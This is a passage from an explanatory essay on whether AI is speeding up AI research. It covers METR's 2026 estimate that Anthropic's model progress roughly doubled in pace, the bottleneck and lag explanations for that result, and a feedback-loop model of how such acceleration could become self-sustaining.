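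A laboratory can write eight times as much code without making much faster progress. One explanation is that other steps become the bottleneck, since people still have to review the code and experiments still need compute. If writing code takes up 30% of research time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. Some of the additional code also goes into work that nobody would have bothered with before.

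The other explanation is that better code takes time to produce a better model. Researchers first have to use it to run better experiments, then apply the results in a training run that may last months. The public sees the outcome only when the company releases the model. METR therefore calls measured capability a lagging indicator of how much AI is speeding up research. A score from September may largely reflect work from the previous winter, when coding agents were weaker.

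Under both explanations, code booms at first while the trend in capability stays the same. If there is only a delay, the trend should steepen once the new models are ready, whereas a lasting bottleneck would leave it unchanged. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right in September, because the laboratories had not yet released their newest models.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

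METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and concluded, in a report published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

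This result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three models that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later estimated about 1.7 times.

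These figures weaken Naam's claim that progress hasn't sped up, and they suggest that at least part of the gap between code output and capability was due to a delay. But the pace of progress only doubled while code output rose eightfold, so bottlenecks may also explain part of the gap.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, algorithms in the broad sense, including data and training methods, must have improved much more than twice as fast as before. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, growing training compute adds about 10 ECI points a year and better algorithms add about 7. For the total to rise 1.9-fold while the contribution from compute stays the same, algorithms would have to add about 22 points a year, or three times as many as before. This rough calculation treats Anthropic's index as equivalent to Epoch's.

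METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which fits the NanoGPT results, in which agents working alone added little. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates these figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over, which the apple-picking model gives some reason to doubt.

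METR's investigation also saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously limit Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. Nobody outside the laboratories has examined this question more closely. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. The finding also concerns a company that keeps buying chips, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

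Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster. The remaining evidence relies heavily on an index that favours tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

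Even so, the result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that effective training compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and a group of experienced forecasters gave 8%. METR's central estimate is still below a threefold acceleration, but its range extends to threefold or more.

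### Can a doubling sustain itself?

The pace of progress can double without the loop passing Cunningham and colleagues' test. If the loop's strength is 0.5 and the numbers of researchers and chips keep growing as before, each ECI point from these outside inputs leads to another half point through AI's help with research, then a quarter point, and so on. The total is two points, so progress eventually settles at twice its old pace. Progress would slow down if the outside inputs stopped growing.

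A feedback loop of strength L, where L is below 1, eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − L). The economists' estimate of 0.56 gives a multiplier of 2.3, close to what METR found, while the estimate of 0.19 for a labour share of a third gives 1.2. The feedback at Anthropic may therefore be stronger than in the most cautious calculations but still too weak to sustain itself. This comparison is rough because the full effect takes time to build up. If a loop doubled the pace within a year, its strength may be above 0.5 and the pace may still be rising.

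The response may also be growing quickly. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if fewer than about 4.5 ECI points separate the two models. If labour is only a third of research, the gap would have to be under 1.5 points. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

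Better evidence would have to come from the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. In November 2026, OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it can reveal an acceleration that benchmarks miss. However, estimating the strength of the feedback loop would also require knowing how much compute each result used, and perplexity leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning.
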